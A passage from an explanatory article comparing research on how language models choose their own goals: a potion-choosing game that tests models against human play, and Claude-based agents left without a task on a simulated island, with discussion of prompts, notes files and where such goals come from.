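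| Gemini 2.5 Pro | standard | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| | reasoning | 79% | 100% | 30% |
| | student | 77% | 98% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | standard | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| | reasoning | 99% | 32% | 98% |
| | student | 88% | 23% | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | standard | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| | reasoning | 85% | 38% | 69% |
| | student | 68% | 20% | 94% |

Reasoning made all three models better at brewing the potions they had chosen. Qwen3 and Gemini also switched potions noticeably more often, but GPT-5 became even more repetitive. The student prompt hardly affected GPT-5 or Qwen3, but it made Gemini go through all the potions in a fixed order about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

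The models had played through text, whereas people had played on a screen. To check whether this explained the results, Molinaro and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a 2026 model that can operate a web browser, play a reconstruction of the original game. It repeated the last potion in 84% of trials and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat ingredients whether or not they worked, and its median success rate in the free trials was zero. The text format was therefore not the main cause of the narrow choices, although difficulty with the visual interface may have lowered this model's success.

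A second game tested how long players stick with a goal. Players filled a net with one kind of sea animal and lost its contents if they switched to another. People tend to persist after switching has become the better choice. GPT-5 persisted even longer, while Centaur switched too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each of those. Gemini and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people. The human data for this game was public, so Gemini may have seen it in training.

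### Thirty hours on an island

The agents of Cloos and colleagues could do many more things. Their island has hills of different heights, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent reads the position and shape of every object as text and controls its body with six commands, such as jump, pick up and throw. Every hour, the program restores the island and clears the conversation, leaving only the agent's own files. The 13 agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, inside the programming assistant Claude Code.

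The agents had no task but a good deal of guidance. Their instructions began, "You are a being living in your world." A file about the agent's character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

All 13 agents found things to do, and their activities soon diverged. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built towers of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 made a different picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Agent 9 used the ring as a basketball hoop, bowled with the rock and spelled its name in cubes. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart in the ring's memory. Agent 1 arranged eight blocks in a circle and set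 itself the challenge of hopping all the way around without touching the ground. Some agents also paused, answering the automatic messages with a single full stop.

The agents also had to decide for themselves whether they had succeeded. Agent 10 set out to juggle two blocks, catching and rethrowing each in turn, and its own program counted ten successful cycles out of ten. The agent recorded this as a breakthrough and built a monument to it. Later, it checked a longer attempt and found that the "catches" had come too quickly for the blocks to have left its hands and returned. It cancelled the record and tried again with a stricter test. In Colas and colleagues' terms, the agent had written its own goal-achievement function, found a fault in it and replaced it, although nothing in the environment required it to make this correction.

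The descriptions of the agents' behaviour depend partly on other language models. Cloos and colleagues watched recordings to draw up a list of activities, then had Claude Opus 4.7 label the transcripts. A fixed list can miss differences between activities that share a label.

### What the agents had learned

In the later one-hour tests, the best experienced agent built 16 five-block towers, and the best new one built six. Three of the 13 experienced agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, compared with more than half of the new ones. The groups were about equal at building a single tall tower, though two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

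New agents sometimes made the same discoveries within an hour. One built two towers from the 12 cubes it had and declared the job finished. It then explored, threw the rock and found that a hard impact produces extra cubes, which it used to complete five towers.

The model's weights never changed, so any lasting knowledge had to be in the agent's files. Cloos and colleagues deleted notes from three agents' files and ran each version five times on every test. One of them, agent 1, had learned to throw in mid-jump. Without its notes on this technique, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it placed more objects there in the other test, apparently because it went back to carrying them up by hand, which was slower but more reliable. Each set of five runs used the same agent's notes, so the results show that particular notes mattered, but not how often notes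 help agents in general.

The mid-jump throw works because a thrown block keeps part of the agent's speed. A coding model added this rule while writing the simulator, though the researchers had not asked for it.

### Runs without the curiosity prompt

To test how much the character description mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents on Claude Opus 4.7 without it and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that the description's words about curiosity and boredom were not the main cause of the agents' behaviour.

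Agents given the shorter prompt still had a template for their notes, with instructions to record useful techniques and to mark untested ideas as hypotheses, along with what would confirm or refute them. These instructions could encourage an agent to experiment even though they didn't include the word "curious", so the shorter prompt was not neutral.

Changing the model had a larger effect. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, both 2026 models, did far fewer kinds of things, even though they had the full description of a curious character. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a picture or pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying files or resting than Claude's agents did. These agents also used different programming assistants, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

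### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Language models look repetitive in the potion game and inventive on the island. Some of this difference must come from the setting rather than from the newer models used on the island, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both experiments. It favoured the first potion in every run of the potion game. On the island, where Cloos and colleagues also ran 13 agents on it for ten hours each, it made up rules for itself and returned to old activities in new forms. A Claude model that rated the transcripts judged that Sonnet 4.5 did so less than Opus 4.7 but more than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

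In the potion game, a player can show variety only by switching between six options, and has nothing left to discover after learning all the recipes. On the island, an agent can vary a goal without abandoning it. Agent 12, for example, chose to make a picture 25 times in a row but varied what it drew. If the researchers had recorded only a category for each hour, its behavior would have looked much like that of GPT-5, which kept choosing one potion.

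The potion game also gives a model little chance to plan. In each trial, the model is prompted for a potion number and then ingredients, and GPT-5 did this with its reasoning set to the minimum. Even in the version that prompted the model to reason, the program did not carry the reasoning over to the next trial. The agents on the island could write down an idea in one hour and return to it in the next. They also received repeated reminders to keep going, while the model in the potion game only received the same question again.

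The choice of model still matters. Gemini explored widely in the potion game, and Opus 4.7 did more on the island than GPT-5.5 under nearly the same conditions. Molinaro and colleagues tested neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.7 would have learned all six recipes. They caution that newer models may behave differently.

The two experiments also had different aims. Molinaro and colleagues tested whether models choose goals as people do, while Cloos and colleagues tested whether agents without a task would find varied things to do and learn from them. No people played on the island for comparison, and an agent could be inventive there but still choose very differently from a person.

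### In what sense the goals are the model's own

Agent 12's goal of drawing a sailboat was self-generated in the sense that no person or dataset supplied it as a task, but the prompt and the model's training shaped what the agent was likely to propose. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, for example, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to be curious and to propose its own tasks on a computer. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs that recognise square numbers. All of these are common exercises in the kind of data the model had trained on.

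That agent's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. It looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged this, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. When it did not record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same task in the next run. If a person asked for something newer, it adjusted its next choice but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

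Changing the prompt can show how much it influences a model's goals. If the goals change too, as they did for Nachkov and colleagues, the person who wrote the prompt partly set them. If they stay much the same, as on the island without the character description, they probably come more from the model's training. But people designed that training too, so in neither case would the goals be free of outside influence, and children's goals are not free of it either.

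These systems differ in which decisions the model makes. In Absolute Zero, the model writes each problem, but a fixed formula determines which problems are good and a code interpreter checks the answers. In the potion game, the model picks its goal from a list. On the island, the agent decides what to attempt, what counts as success and when to stop. The player in SIMA 2 makes none of these decisions, because separate models set its tasks and score its attempts.

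The systems also differ in how long a goal lasts and what it leads to. Absolute Zero updates the network after each round, so the problems it chooses change the model that will choose the next ones. On the island, a goal lasts beyond the hour only if the agent writes it down. All 13 agents began with the same model, instructions and island, so the differences between them came from chance and from what each one did and recorded. Agent 12 noted as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. The note was false, since other agents climbed the hills by jumping. Agent 12 never set foot on a raised platform, which may be one reason it spent most of its 30 hours making pictures on the ground.
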